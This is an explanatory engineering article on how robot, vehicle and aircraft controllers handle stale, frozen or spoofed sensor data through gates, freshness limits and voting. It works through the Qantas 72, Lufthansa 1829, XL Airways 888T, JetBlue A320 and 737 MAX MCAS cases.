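# Sensor spoofing and outdated estimates in robots and autonomous vehicles: freshness limits, sensor disagreement and fallback rules

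## How a controller comes to act on a false or outdated picture

Robots, drones and self-driving cars steer by an estimate of the world around them. Each has a controller, a program that turns sensor data into commands for motors and brakes. The controller receives readings, each of which is a value or image from a sensor with the time it was measured. It uses them to compute a state estimate, which is its current best value for something it cannot observe exactly, such as the machine's position. Many controllers also keep a world model, a stored picture of the surroundings with a way to predict how they change.

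A controller's estimate can be false because a sensor has failed, something in the surroundings has misled it, or someone has deliberately made it report false data that looks valid, which engineers call spoofing. The estimate can also be out of date, meaning it was correct for an earlier moment. Either error can occur even when every reading passes its checks. Engineers limit the damage with thresholds on how far a reading may stray, limits on how old it may be, rules for handling sensors that disagree, and a safe behaviour the controller switches to when it can no longer rely on its inputs.

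A warehouse robot carrying shelves along an aisle at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, covers 30 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. An image of the aisle that is 200 milliseconds old therefore shows every stationary obstacle ahead 30 centimetres farther away than it now is.

### From the sensor to the wheels

A robot's depth camera, which measures the distance to every point in its view, captures an image. The camera's electronics write the image to a memory buffer, software adds a timestamp, a network carries the image to the main computer, and a validity check accepts or discards it. The computer then combines the image with other readings, such as the count of wheel turns, to update its estimate of where the robot and the obstacles are. A planner picks a speed and a direction, and the motors carry them out. Every step adds delay. Errors can arise when the camera captures the image,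 through glare or a dirty lens, and also later, when software timestamps the image or the computer combines it with other readings.

A controller can misjudge the age of an image if the timestamp doesn't mark the moment of exposure. *Zephyron* (2026), a design proposal for a solar-assisted mobile robot, notes that an image may become available in the buffer some time after it was exposed. Stamping the image on arrival is worse. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that the time of receipt doesn't show how long exposure, transport and queueing took, so an image delayed in a congested network looks new.

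Sensor fusion can produce an error from two correct readings taken at different times. Suppose the camera measures an obstacle 2.0 metres ahead when the robot is at the 10.0-metre mark of its aisle, which puts the obstacle at 12.0 metres. If the computer combines that image with a wheel count taken 200 milliseconds later, when the robot has reached 10.3 metres, it places the obstacle at 12.3 metres. *Physical AI* gives the example of combining a recent force measurement with an old image, and calls the result "a plausible state that never existed". Its remedies are to align the readings to a common time, project the older one forward with a motion model, or mark the combination as unfit for the decision being made.

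Real vehicles face this problem continuously because their components run at different rates. In *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yano and Azumi (2026) trace how data moves through Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving cars. One branch computes the car's position under a 20-millisecond deadline, while another detects and tracks objects on a 100-millisecond timer. The planner combines their outputs, and a control program on a 30-millisecond timer turns the plan into steering and braking. The car may act wrongly even when every component produces a correct result, because the data have grown stale or the planner has combined data from different moments.

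Age, the quantity that matters here, is the time between a measurement and the moment an action based on it takes effect. Specialists in real-time software count the same way: *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026), on a widely used set of robot software, defines maximum data age backward from the actuation to its cause. Age never reaches zero. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, a mathematical study of surveillance and command systems, shows that the age of a sensor's data climbs by one second per second and falls when a new observation arrives, but only as far as the delay that this observation met on its way. For a sensor that measures at regular intervals, the average follows:

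average age = fixed delay + half the interval between measurements

Suppose a robot's camera takes ten images a second and the fixed delays, from exposure until the brakes engage, add up to 150 milliseconds. The image the robot is acting on is then 150 + 50 = 200 milliseconds old on average, and its age ranges from 150 to 250 milliseconds. In Monzon Baeza's port-surveillance scenario, waiting for the next measurement added 2.4 to 5.2 times as much delay as the processing and transmission chain, so a faster network could have removed only the smaller part.

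A reading's age doesn't establish whether it is correct, since a fresh reading can be false and an hour-old reading of a wall's position is usually still right. *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State* (2026) makes this explicit for the standard measure of age, which counts the time since the latest received update was generated, regardless of what that update contains.

### Four histories behind one number

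A robot's forward sensor may give a reading of 3.0 metres when a pallet is 2.0 metres ahead, for several reasons. The sensor may be broken and repeating the last distance it measured. Shiny plastic wrap on the pallet may be deflecting the beam, so that the sensor correctly times an echo from a rack behind it. Someone may be spoofing the sensor. Or the reading may be two-thirds of a second old, taken when the pallet really was 3.0 metres away.

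The controller receives the same number in all four cases, but the right response differs. A broken sensor needs replacing, and the controller should ignore it until then. A misled sensor may work perfectly again a metre further on, or a different kind of sensor may detect what it missed. With a spoofed sensor, the controller has to allow for the next reading also being false, in whatever way does the most harm. A late reading still contains good information, and the controller can correct it if it has the true time of measurement.

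In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and vehicles that run on learned models, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same perception failure. They treat accidental faults and attacks together because both can lead, through perception and planning, to the same collision. This is sensible for the immediate decision to brake, but less so for later decisions, because random faults seldom affect several sensors at once in a consistent way, while an attacker may try to cause such a consistent error.

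Many sensors attach a "valid" flag to their data, and none of the four conditions necessarily changes it. Depending on the device, the flag means that the sensor passed its self-test, that the value lies within the permitted range, or that the message arrived complete and in the right format. The reflection off the plastic wrap meets all of these criteria, and so does the late reading, unless its time is also checked. Feng and colleagues write that messages can pass every protocol and data-type check and still violate physical or timing constraints, so that the machine operates on what they call a "coherent but false state".

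### Prediction and correction

To catch such readings the controller needs something to compare them with, and the usual choice is its own prediction. Most state estimators repeat a cycle of two steps. First the controller predicts the present state from the previous estimate and the known motion. Then it takes the new reading, computes the residual (the difference between the reading and the value it predicted), and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. For a single quantity:

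new estimate = prediction + gain × residual

The gain is a number that sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction (a gain of 0) toward the sensor reading (a gain of 1). In the Kalman filter, the best-known version of the cycle, the controller calculates the gain from the uncertainty of both, and lowers it when the sensor is noisier relative to the prediction.

Suppose the warehouse robot last estimated its position at 10.00 metres and is moving at 1.5 metres per second. It predicts that it will be at 10.30 metres 200 milliseconds later. At that moment, a laser scanner, which fixes the robot's position by matching the walls to a map, gives 10.40 metres. The residual, or the difference between the measured and predicted positions, is 0.10 metres. With a gain of 0.3, the new estimate is 10.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 10.33 metres.

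Now suppose the scanner is accurate but its readings arrive 200 milliseconds late, and the controller treats them as current. The controller correctly predicts that the robot is at 10.30 metres, but the reading is 10.00, so the residual is −0.30. The new estimate is 10.30 − 0.09 = 10.21 metres, which is wrong by 9 centimetres. If the lag persists, each update moves the estimate closer to the old position. After ten updates the error is about 29 centimetres, but the next residual is less than one centimetre.

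The residual is thus largest at the start and shrinks as the estimate goes wrong, so a controller that monitors residuals is most likely to detect the error in the first few updates. If the lag builds up gradually, as it does when a queue of unprocessed messages slowly fills, the residual may never be large. With the same gain and an extra 10 milliseconds of delay per update, the residual in this example settles at 5 centimetres, however far the estimate falls behind.

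### Four rules and what they cost

The controller accepts a reading only if its residual is no larger than a tolerance threshold. This test is called a gate. A common form, the chi-squared gate, scales the threshold to the expected uncertainty. The late scanner reading above would fail a gate set at 20 centimetres but pass one set at 40 centimetres.

The tighter gate causes more false alarms. If ordinary noise pushes one residual in a thousand past 20 centimetres, a robot that takes five readings a second will take 144,000 in an eight-hour shift, and a 20-centimetre gate will raise 144 false alarms. Narrowing the gate to 12 centimetres raises that number to roughly 7,000 if the noise follows a bell curve. A robot that stopped for each of them would be useless, and its operators would soon widen the gate or switch it off.

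Designers can make this choice less stark by setting a confirmation time, which is how long a discrepancy must last before the controller treats it as a fault. If the robot requires two bad residuals in a row, and the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next, false alarms drop from 144 per shift to about one in seven shifts. Waiting for the second reading delays detection by another 200 milliseconds, during which the robot travels 30 centimetres. The lower false alarm rate doesn't hold for disturbances that last, such as low sun through a loading door, because they affect consecutive readings. *Physical AI* states that confirmation over time can reduce false alarms but must leave enough time for protective action.

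While it waits, the controller still needs a value. It can hold, which means it keeps using the last accepted value and ignores the current readings. Holding a battery's temperature for one second is harmless, but holding this robot's position for that long produces an error of 1.5 metres. Carrying the position estimate forward from the wheel count is much better, as long as the wheels do not slip.

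A freshness limit is the greatest age at which a reading or an estimate can still be used for a given action. *Zephyron* bases this limit on the available clearance and the measured stopping behaviour. If the camera showed 1.2 metres of free floor and the robot needs 0.75 metres to brake, it can travel 0.45 metres before braking. It covers that distance in 300 milliseconds, which is the limit for stationary obstacles. The limit is shorter if a person is walking towards the robot. The test in *Physical AI* adds the possible error between the sensor's clock and the controller's to the estimated age before comparing it with the limit. With a clock error of up to 20 milliseconds, the estimated age can therefore be at most 280 milliseconds for this robot.

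The same robot can need different freshness limits for different tasks. *Beyond Freshness and Semantics* (2026) defines an observation as expired once the growing uncertainty of the estimate based on it exceeds what the task allows. If a position fix is accurate to 4 centimetres, the wheel count adds 2 centimetres of uncertainty per second, and the aisle allows 10 centimetres in total, the fix lasts three seconds, ten times as long as the obstacle image.

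When sensors contradict one another, a disagreement rule determines whether the controller takes the middle value, follows the majority, excludes the odd one out or stops. Feng and colleagues give the example of a camera that indicates a sudden change of speed while the inertial sensors, which measure acceleration, register none. A monitor can flag this conflict after allowing for noise and timing. Such cross-checks protect much better against a single bad sensor than against a common cause, such as ice, rain or one attacker, that makes several sensors wrong together.

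Requiring several sensors to agree makes false readings less dangerous, but it can also make outdated ones more dangerous. Monzon Baeza shows that such a decision is as old as the oldest reading it requires. With three cameras like the one above, each timed independently, the average age is 175 milliseconds if any one of them is enough and 225 milliseconds if all three must confirm. The gap widens sharply when one sensor is slow. In one of the study's examples, a decision that required all three sources exceeded its age limit 45 per cent of the time, although the two fast sources were never stale.

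When these rules leave the controller without a usable estimate, it needs a fallback, the behaviour it switches to when it no longer relies on its inputs or its main program. The warehouse robot's fallback is to brake. *Physical AI* warns against using the same fallback for every machine: a gripper holding a load may have to keep squeezing, and an arm that holds itself up against gravity needs controlled braking, since cutting the power would let it drop. Repeating the last command is especially dangerous when that command was a speed or a force. The fallback must also work without the data that caused the problem. In the Autoware configuration that Yano and Azumi describe, the emergency stop navigates by dead reckoning, which estimates the car's position from its own measured motion, and copies of the necessary programs run on a second computer.

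Tightening any of the four rules makes the machine stop more often for harmless noise, while loosening it lets more real errors reach the motors. A needless stop does little harm in an empty aisle, but it is dangerous on a motorway and impossible in flight, so no setting carries over from one machine to another.

### Why stale data needs no attacker

Recent security surveys of embodied AI (learned systems that act through a physical body) devote much of their space to attacks, but they also list outdated state as a hazard of normal operation. Feng and colleagues write that ordinary events, namely lost network packets, drifting clocks, overrunning programs and stale state estimates, can put a robot out of sync with its surroundings much as an injected message would.

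*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies the design of these machines as a further cause. A language model or similar program interprets the instruction slowly, a planner runs from time to time, and the motor control runs at high frequency. People and objects move between plans, but the control program keeps executing the old one. Some robot policies make this problem worse by computing a whole sequence of movements, called an action chunk, from one observation.

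Delay can also make a machine unstable even when every value is correct. Ma and colleagues cite attacks that destabilised networked control systems just by delaying messages. For example, when the warehouse robot drifts to the right, it steers left to return to the middle of the aisle. If its position data is old, it keeps steering left after it has crossed the middle, then corrects too late in the other direction. The swings grow if the corrections are strong enough. Network congestion can cause the same instability without an attack.

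The delay also varies. Yano and Azumi report that the running time of driving software depends strongly on the number of objects and the complexity of the scene, and they conclude that designers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines. A robot therefore tends to have its oldest data in a crowded aisle, where people and vehicles are most likely to cross its path. Testing a freshness limit only in an empty warehouse would not reveal these longer delays.

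## Qantas Flight 72: a held value that expired onto a bad reading

A controller that holds an old value must eventually return to current readings, and the rule for that return can fail even when the rest of the filter works. On 7 October 2008, a failure of this kind injured at least 119 people on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated the accident for three years. Its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), shows how false data from one of three redundant units got through software that had filtered out almost all the other false data on that flight.

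The data concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, so the A330's flight control computers push the nose down when they calculate that the angle is too high. They get the angle from three air data inertial reference units, which process measurements of airflow, pressure and motion. Each unit has its own angle-of-attack sensor.

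### Two pitch-downs in three minutes

At 12:40:26 local time, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, for many quantities. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of mostly false warnings. Two minutes later the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 690 feet. The computers' nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At 12:45:08 the nose dropped again, to 3.5 degrees below the horizon.

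The two pitch-downs hurt nine of the 12 crew and at least 110 of the 303 passengers. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and the ATSB found that they and those standing fared substantially worse than the rest. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

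Unit 1 had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. According to *Beast in the machine*, Flight Safety Australia's retrospective on the accident, the unit sent altitude data labelled as angle of attack. It marked nearly all of its inertial data as invalid but its angle-of-attack data as valid, because none of its built-in tests could detect this kind of mix-up. The ATSB never established what triggered the fault. It considered a software error, electromagnetic interference and other causes unlikely, and had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

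### The filter, step by step

The flight control computers did not rely on the "valid" flag alone. They processed the three angle-of-attack values as follows:

1. Every 40 milliseconds, each computer compared the three values with their median, the middle one of the three. If a value differed from the median by more than a threshold for longer than one second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
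2. For steering, the computer used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and it limited how fast this average could change.
3. As soon as sensor 1 or sensor 2 differed too much from the median, the computer held the last valid average for 1.2 seconds and ignored the current values of both.
4. When the hold ended, the computer accepted the average of the current values from sensors 1 and 2 for one sample. It applied no rate limit to this sample and did not compare it with the median. Then it returned to normal operation.

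The one-second count in step 1 kept running during the hold. Airbus told the ATSB that it had chosen 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could use a remembered angle while manoeuvring, so the figure was a freshness limit. For the same reason, the designers prevented a second hold from starting until the computer had taken in a new value.

This combination handled the faults that the designers had in mind. Suppose sensor 1 jumps from 2.3° to 20° and stays there. The hold starts at once, the computer rejects unit 1 after one second, and at 1.2 seconds it switches to the average of sensors 2 and 3. The false value never reaches the controls. A runaway value, which climbs steadily, shifts the average slightly until it crosses the threshold, and the computer then treats it the same way. If sensor 1 spikes once for half a second, it recovers well before the hold ends, so the sample taken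 in step 4 is sound. Further spikes during the 1.2-second hold are also harmless if they end before the hold does.

By the end of a hold, a lasting fault would already have led to rejection and a short one would have passed. The designers had not provided for a fault that went away and came back.

### The sequence that got through

Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation. The sequence began with the angle of attack at 2.3°:

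| Time | Sensor 1 | Flight control computer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First spike begins | Holds 2.3° |
| Before 1.0 s | First spike ends | Keeps unit 1, because the deviation lasted less than a second |
| Before 1.2 s | Second spike begins, at 50.6° | Still holds 2.3° |
| 1.2 s | Still at 50.6° | Ends the hold and accepts about 26° |
| About 1.6 s | Second spike ends | Lets the estimate fall back gradually |

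The accepted value was the plain average of a false reading and a true one:

(50.6° + 2.3°) ÷ 2 = 26.45°

An angle of 26° triggered two protective functions at once. One, which prevents stalls, could move the elevators (the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose) by about 4° at that moment. The other, which counteracts the tendency of a swept-wing aircraft to pitch up at high speed, could add 6°. The flight recorder showed the sum, 10° of nose-down elevator. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks did not affect the aircraft's pitch.

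The rate limit normally protects the estimate from sudden jumps. The computer did not apply it when the estimate jumped from 2.3° to 26°, but did apply it as the estimate fell back, so the false estimate lasted longer than the spike that caused it.

A large enough error would have produced a smaller dive, because an estimate above 30° would have switched the computers to a reduced mode without the stall protection, leaving 6° of elevator movement. With sensor 2 at 2.3°, sensor 1 would have had to read more than 57.7° to push the estimate past that limit. Averaging with sensor 2 nearly halved the faulty reading, so the 30° check on the final estimate was too loose to catch it.

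The aircraft had three of these primary computers, each with two channels that checked each other's results. The channels sampled the sensor data at slightly different moments, so their angle-of-attack values briefly differed, and computer 1 stopped controlling the elevators. Its replacements ran the same algorithm on the same data. The second pitch-down happened while computer 2 was in control, after at least four spikes that triggered two holds. By then further faults had put the system into its reduced mode, and the elevators moved by only about 6°. The spare computers protected against the failure of one computer, but not against the flawed rule, because all three used it.

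Below 500 feet, the stall protection used a different confirmation time. It acted only if the high angle had lasted two seconds, and the computers would already have rejected the unit if a spike had lasted that long. The other function worked only above 65 per cent of the speed of sound with the flaps and landing gear retracted. The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed the aircraft.

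### Why the computers did not use the median

For most other quantities, the A330's computers used the median of the three units. The median of 50.6° and two values near 2.3° is about 2.3°, so that method would have rejected the spikes on Flight 72.

Angle of attack was treated differently because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. In a sideslip, when the aircraft moves slightly sideways through the air, the airflow differs between the two sides. If the left sensor then reads 2° and both right sensors read 4°, the median is 4°, regardless of which side is more accurate. Averaging sensors 1 and 2 gives 3°, which weights the two sides equally.

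Airbus's first design for the A330 and its sister model, the A340, copied the A320's algorithm, which had no hold. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong and outvoted the correct one on the left, so the computers rejected it. To fix this, Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second hold, but the redesign introduced the flaw behind the 2008 accident.

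### Why neither reviews nor service exposed it

Airbus put the new algorithm through safety assessment, simulation and tests. The safety assessment covered the outcome that later occurred, a pitch-down command the crew could not counteract, but it identified only one cause: two units sending false angles at the same time. Airbus calculated the probability of that combination at less than one in a billion per flight hour. It had also considered runaways and spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle both.

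The engineers relied partly on a list of possible failures from the maker of the air data units, which did not include repeated spikes. They knew single spikes occurred on many flights, but in their experience any one flight had very few. Under the written requirements, the system had to behave acceptably if one of the three values ran away. The ATSB doubted that a broader requirement, covering every failure of a single unit, would have led to more tests, because the engineers already believed the algorithm met it. A regulator was also unlikely to notice the problem, because the certifying authority would generally see only the final design.

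According to the ATSB, a systematic examination of how the algorithm responded to all types of input in each of its modes, and especially during transitions between modes, could have revealed the problem. This would be an enormous task for a whole flight control system, but it was far more manageable for one altered algorithm. The examination would have included tests across a range of spike timings.

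Service experience was a poor way to find the flaw, which did harm only if a unit sent repeated spikes and one of them coincided with the end of a hold. Operators know of three occasions on which this type of unit sent repeated spikes, in over 128 million hours of operation. On the first, in September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft as in the 2008 accident produced false stall warnings for half an hour without any reported effect on the flight path. Airbus said that it had not known of any such event before the accident. Even if it had, it could easily have taken the 2006 flight as proof that the filter worked.

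The A330 and A340 fleet flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009 with one such pitch-down, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million flight hours. European guidance classed an effect of this severity as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", and allowed up to ten per 100 million hours, so the aircraft met the certification requirement. Airbus had set itself a stricter target of one per billion hours. The observed rate was about 36 times that target, although a single event gives only a rough estimate of a rate.

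### Ending a hold safely

After the accident, Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with a unit that behaved this way, then redesigned the algorithm. According to Flight Safety Australia, the new software was meant to stop the flight control system from accepting a single rogue angle-of-attack value. Airbus also reviewed the algorithms for other quantities and found minor weaknesses in handling repeated spikes, which mattered only when one of the three units was already out of use. The maker of the units agreed to improve their self-tests, and Qantas later switched to another manufacturer's units.

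The ATSB named several measures that, in hindsight, would have prevented the flaw or reduced its effect. The computers could have limited the rate of change of each sensor's value before averaging, rejected values outside a plausible range, or checked the angle of attack against the aircraft's pitch. The ATSB also cautioned that each extra feature takes processing time and may introduce new errors, as the hold had done.

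A simpler safeguard is to apply the algorithm's own test at the end of a hold as well as at the start. At 1.2 seconds sensor 1 was about 48° away from the median, so repeating the comparison would have caught the second spike. Deciding what to use instead is harder. Extending the hold would have broken the limit on the age of the remembered value. The computers could have used the average of sensors 2 and 3, as they already did after rejecting unit 1, but both sensors are on the right-hand side and could be wrong in a sideslip. Switching off the automatic protections would have avoided a false dive but left the aircraft without them in a real stall. For a hazard like Flight 72's, the average looks the best of the three options, since sensors 2 and 3 would at worst have been a few degrees off.

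The confirmation rule could also have added up deviations over a longer period. It counted only uninterrupted deviation, so a unit could send spikes indefinitely without being rejected, as long as none lasted a full second. Unit 1 had been sending spikes for two minutes before the first pitch-down. A running total of its deviations over, say, the last 30 seconds could have led to its rejection in that time. The threshold would have had to be set carefully, because repeated gusts or sideslips can also make a healthy sensor disagree with the other two, and rejection lasted for the rest of the flight.

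### The JetBlue pitch-down of October 2025

Seventeen years later, on 30 October 2025, another Airbus in cruise suddenly pitched down uncommanded and lost about 100 feet. JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index of American accident records, reproduces this account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which leads the investigation.

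The autopilot stayed on throughout. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigators, the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The notice adds that this probably happened during a switchover between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, which control the elevators and the roll surfaces on the wings. JetBlue's technical staff traced the fault to the second computer, according to the service report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, and the airline replaced it.

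Airbus suspected corrupted data inside the computer, telling airlines and the press that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls" (quoted by AirInsight), and linked the weakness to software version L104. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that a single energetic particle can cause such corruption by flipping a bit in a chip's memory or processor, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, without damaging the hardware.

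On 28 November 2025 Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) instructed airlines to return to the previous software version, L103+, either by loading it or by replacing both computers. Regulators required this before an affected aircraft's next passenger flight. Industry sources told Reuters, in *Airbus orders urgent software fix on A320 jets, threatening global flight disruptions* (2025), that the order could affect around half of the world's A320 fleet, and NDTV reported up to 6,000 aircraft. According to the headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, Airbus had designed the withdrawn version to protect against loss of control in flight.

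The official findings remain provisional. In July 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaced its emergency order with a permanent one, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor". It warns that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear. The directive keeps the ban on L104 but accepts later approved computers as well as those with L103+. The NTSB likewise describes a concern about the computer's software design as a possible factor, and the investigation as ongoing.

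On this evidence, the two events had different mechanisms. On Flight 72, the flight control computers worked as designed but received a false value from a sensor unit. In the JetBlue case, the suspected error arose within a flight control computer, and neither EASA's directive nor the NTSB's account mentions a false sensor reading or an expired hold. The ATSB concluded in 2011 that spikes like those of Flight 72 would not have significantly affected the A320, whose algorithm had no hold, but that conclusion predates the L104 software. A particle strike may have played a part in both events, but investigators have not confirmed it in either.

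Comparing three sensors cannot catch data that a computer corrupts after the comparison. Daniels, who has worked on safety-critical aviation software for decades, writes that the main protection against flipped bits is to have several computers do the same calculation and outvote the one that differs. This would not have helped on Flight 72, because every computer would have reached the same wrong answer. As a second layer, programmers can store three copies of each critical value so that the software can detect a damaged copy and restore it. Daniels and his colleagues did this for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other computer did not cross-check and that its data lacked such copies, but he stresses that this is a guess.

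## Frozen airflow sensors and the 737 MAX: when voting picks the wrong value

In a system with three sensors, two correct ones can outvote a faulty one. On two Airbus flights, in 2008 and 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same angle, so their wrong readings outvoted the correct one. The first flight crashed, killing all seven people on board. On the second, the aircraft dived about 4,000 feet before the captain levelled it. Boeing's 737 MAX had a different weakness, a function that relied on a single sensor. After two crashes Boeing added a comparison with a second sensor, and the computers now switch the function off when the two disagree.

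These sensors are small vanes on the fuselage that turn to line up with the airflow. When ice jams a vane, the sensor keeps sending the angle at which the vane stopped. The value is plausible, the circuit is intact and the data arrive on time, so the reading looks current even though the vane last moved minutes or hours ago.

### XL Airways 888T: a protection that never came

In *Hands across the sea*, BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) describe an A320 check flight. On 27 November 2008, two pilots from XL Airways Germany and one from Air New Zealand took off from Perpignan, in southern France, to check the aircraft's systems at the end of a lease. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into the casings of two of them and froze during the cruise.

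The BEA's final report, quoted in Albright (2016), gives the angles as 4.2° and 3.8°. Both vanes stopped within the same two minutes, and the monitoring gave no warning. About 40 minutes later, at 3,000 feet, the crew slowed the aircraft to watch the stall protection activate. Airbus's manual for acceptance flights specifies 14,000 feet for this check.

As the speed fell, the true angle rose far above 4°, but the computers kept using the frozen values and the protection never activated. The limit speeds on the pilots' displays were too low because they depended on the same values. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the third sensor set off the stall warning at 99 knots, with the nose 18.6° up. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its nose-up stop. The captain applied full power, the nose rose past 50°, and he lost control.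 The recordings end 62 seconds after the first warning.

A different kind of check had caught the fault. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and fuel burnt. The results differed, so the message "CHECK GW" (gross weight) appeared on a cockpit display. The crew didn't notice it, and the flight controls stayed in normal law, the mode in which pilots can expect every protection to work.

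### Lufthansa 1829: how the correct sensor lost the vote

Six years later, a similar pair of frozen values had the opposite effect. Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014. The German accident investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015) includes Airbus's analysis of the flight recorder. Angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze about a minute apart during the climb, near 19,500 feet and at −35 °C. The computers' value stayed at about 4.5° for the next hour and a half.

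At first this did no harm. The stall protection activates above a threshold called AlphaProt, which falls as the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) rises. As the aircraft accelerated, the threshold fell towards the frozen value. The captain saw the band marking AlphaProt on his speed display grow unusually fast.

At 08:03:52 the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft was flying at Mach 0.675, where AlphaProt was 4.2°, and the frozen value exceeded that threshold by 0.3°. With the autopilot engaged, the protection would have activated only if the excess had reached 1°. In manual flight any excess is enough, so it activated at once.

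When the protection is active and the pilot releases the sidestick, the computers move the elevators until the measured angle returns to AlphaProt. The computers lowered the nose and the true angle fell, but the measured angle stayed the same because the sensors were frozen. The aircraft then gained speed, which lowered AlphaProt and widened the gap between it and the measured angle. The nose went from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the descent reached 4,000 feet per minute.

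In this mode, the sidestick's position sets the angle of attack the pilot is demanding, from AlphaProt when the stick is released to a second limit, AlphaMax, when it is fully back. AlphaMax was 5.8° at the start, so a strong pull could demand more than the frozen 4.5° and raise the nose. But AlphaMax falls as Mach number rises. If it had dropped below 4.5°, even full back stick would have demanded less than the frozen value. A month after the flight, Airbus warned airlines that a full pull might not stop such a dive. On this flight, the captain took over and stopped the dive by pulling the stick all the way back, levelling off at 27,000 feet. He then had to hold it more than halfway back to stay level.

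The computers rejected the third sensor's air data unit at 08:04:54, about a minute after the dive began. The rejection therefore didn't cause the dive. As long as units 1 and 2 were available, the computers calculated the angle from those two alone and used the third only for comparison. They compared each value with the mean of all three. If two sensors are frozen at *F* and the third correctly reads *T*, then:

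- mean = (2*F* + *T*) ÷ 3
- distance of the correct sensor from the mean = ⅔ of the gap between *F* and *T*
- distance of each frozen sensor from the mean = ⅓ of that gap

The correct sensor always reaches the threshold first. If the true angle was 1.5°, for example, the mean was 3.5°, so the correct sensor was 2° away from it and the frozen ones only 1°. Comparing each sensor with the median, as on the A330, would also have singled out the correct one, because the median would have been one of the frozen values.

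Because of the vote, troubleshooting also started with the wrong sensor. The aircraft's fault system reported sensor 3 as faulty, and the technicians on the ground suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew did so at 08:36, saw no change and switched it back on. The technicians had all three angles from an automatic message, and at 08:52 they wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Five minutes later they suggested that switching off unit 2 might be enough.

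The crew turned off unit 2 at 08:59, 55 minutes after the dive began. With unit 3 already rejected, this switched the flight controls to alternate law, a mode without this protection. The crew no longer had to pull on the stick, and the autopilot and automatic trim worked again. Unit 1 was still on with its sensor frozen, and the computers had never identified the correct angle. The pilots regained control because the protection had stopped acting on the angle.

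### The 737 MAX: from one sensor to two

On the original 737 MAX, a function called MCAS took the angle of attack from one sensor. When the angle was high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, which made the control column feel heavier to a pilot pulling it. Without MCAS, the column would feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow, because the MAX's engines are larger and mounted farther forward than its predecessor's. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

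The American regulator's return-to-service summary, FAA (2022), explains why sensor readings labelled "valid" could still be wrong. The air data unit can detect a broken circuit but not a bent vane or a bad calibration, and a repair shop had mis-calibrated the Lion Air sensor. MCAS also reset whenever the pilots used and released the electric trim switch, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5° at 0.27° per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevators alone.

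In the new software, each flight control computer compares both sensors once the flaps are up. If they differ by more than 5.5° for what the FAA calls "a specified duration", the computers disable MCAS and the related speed trim function for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5° to allow for the sensors' mechanical and electrical tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors on the older 737-800 is much slower. It requires a 10° difference for at least ten seconds, according to the BEA, as quoted in Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*. If the new software waited that long, MCAS could complete a full command before the computers disabled it.

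While the sensors agree to within 5.5°, the computer takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the previous result was 3°, the left sensor stays at 3° and the right one swings between 1° and 5°. The middle number is always 3°, so the swings have no effect. The result always lies between the two readings, so it can't be more than 5.5° from the correct reading.

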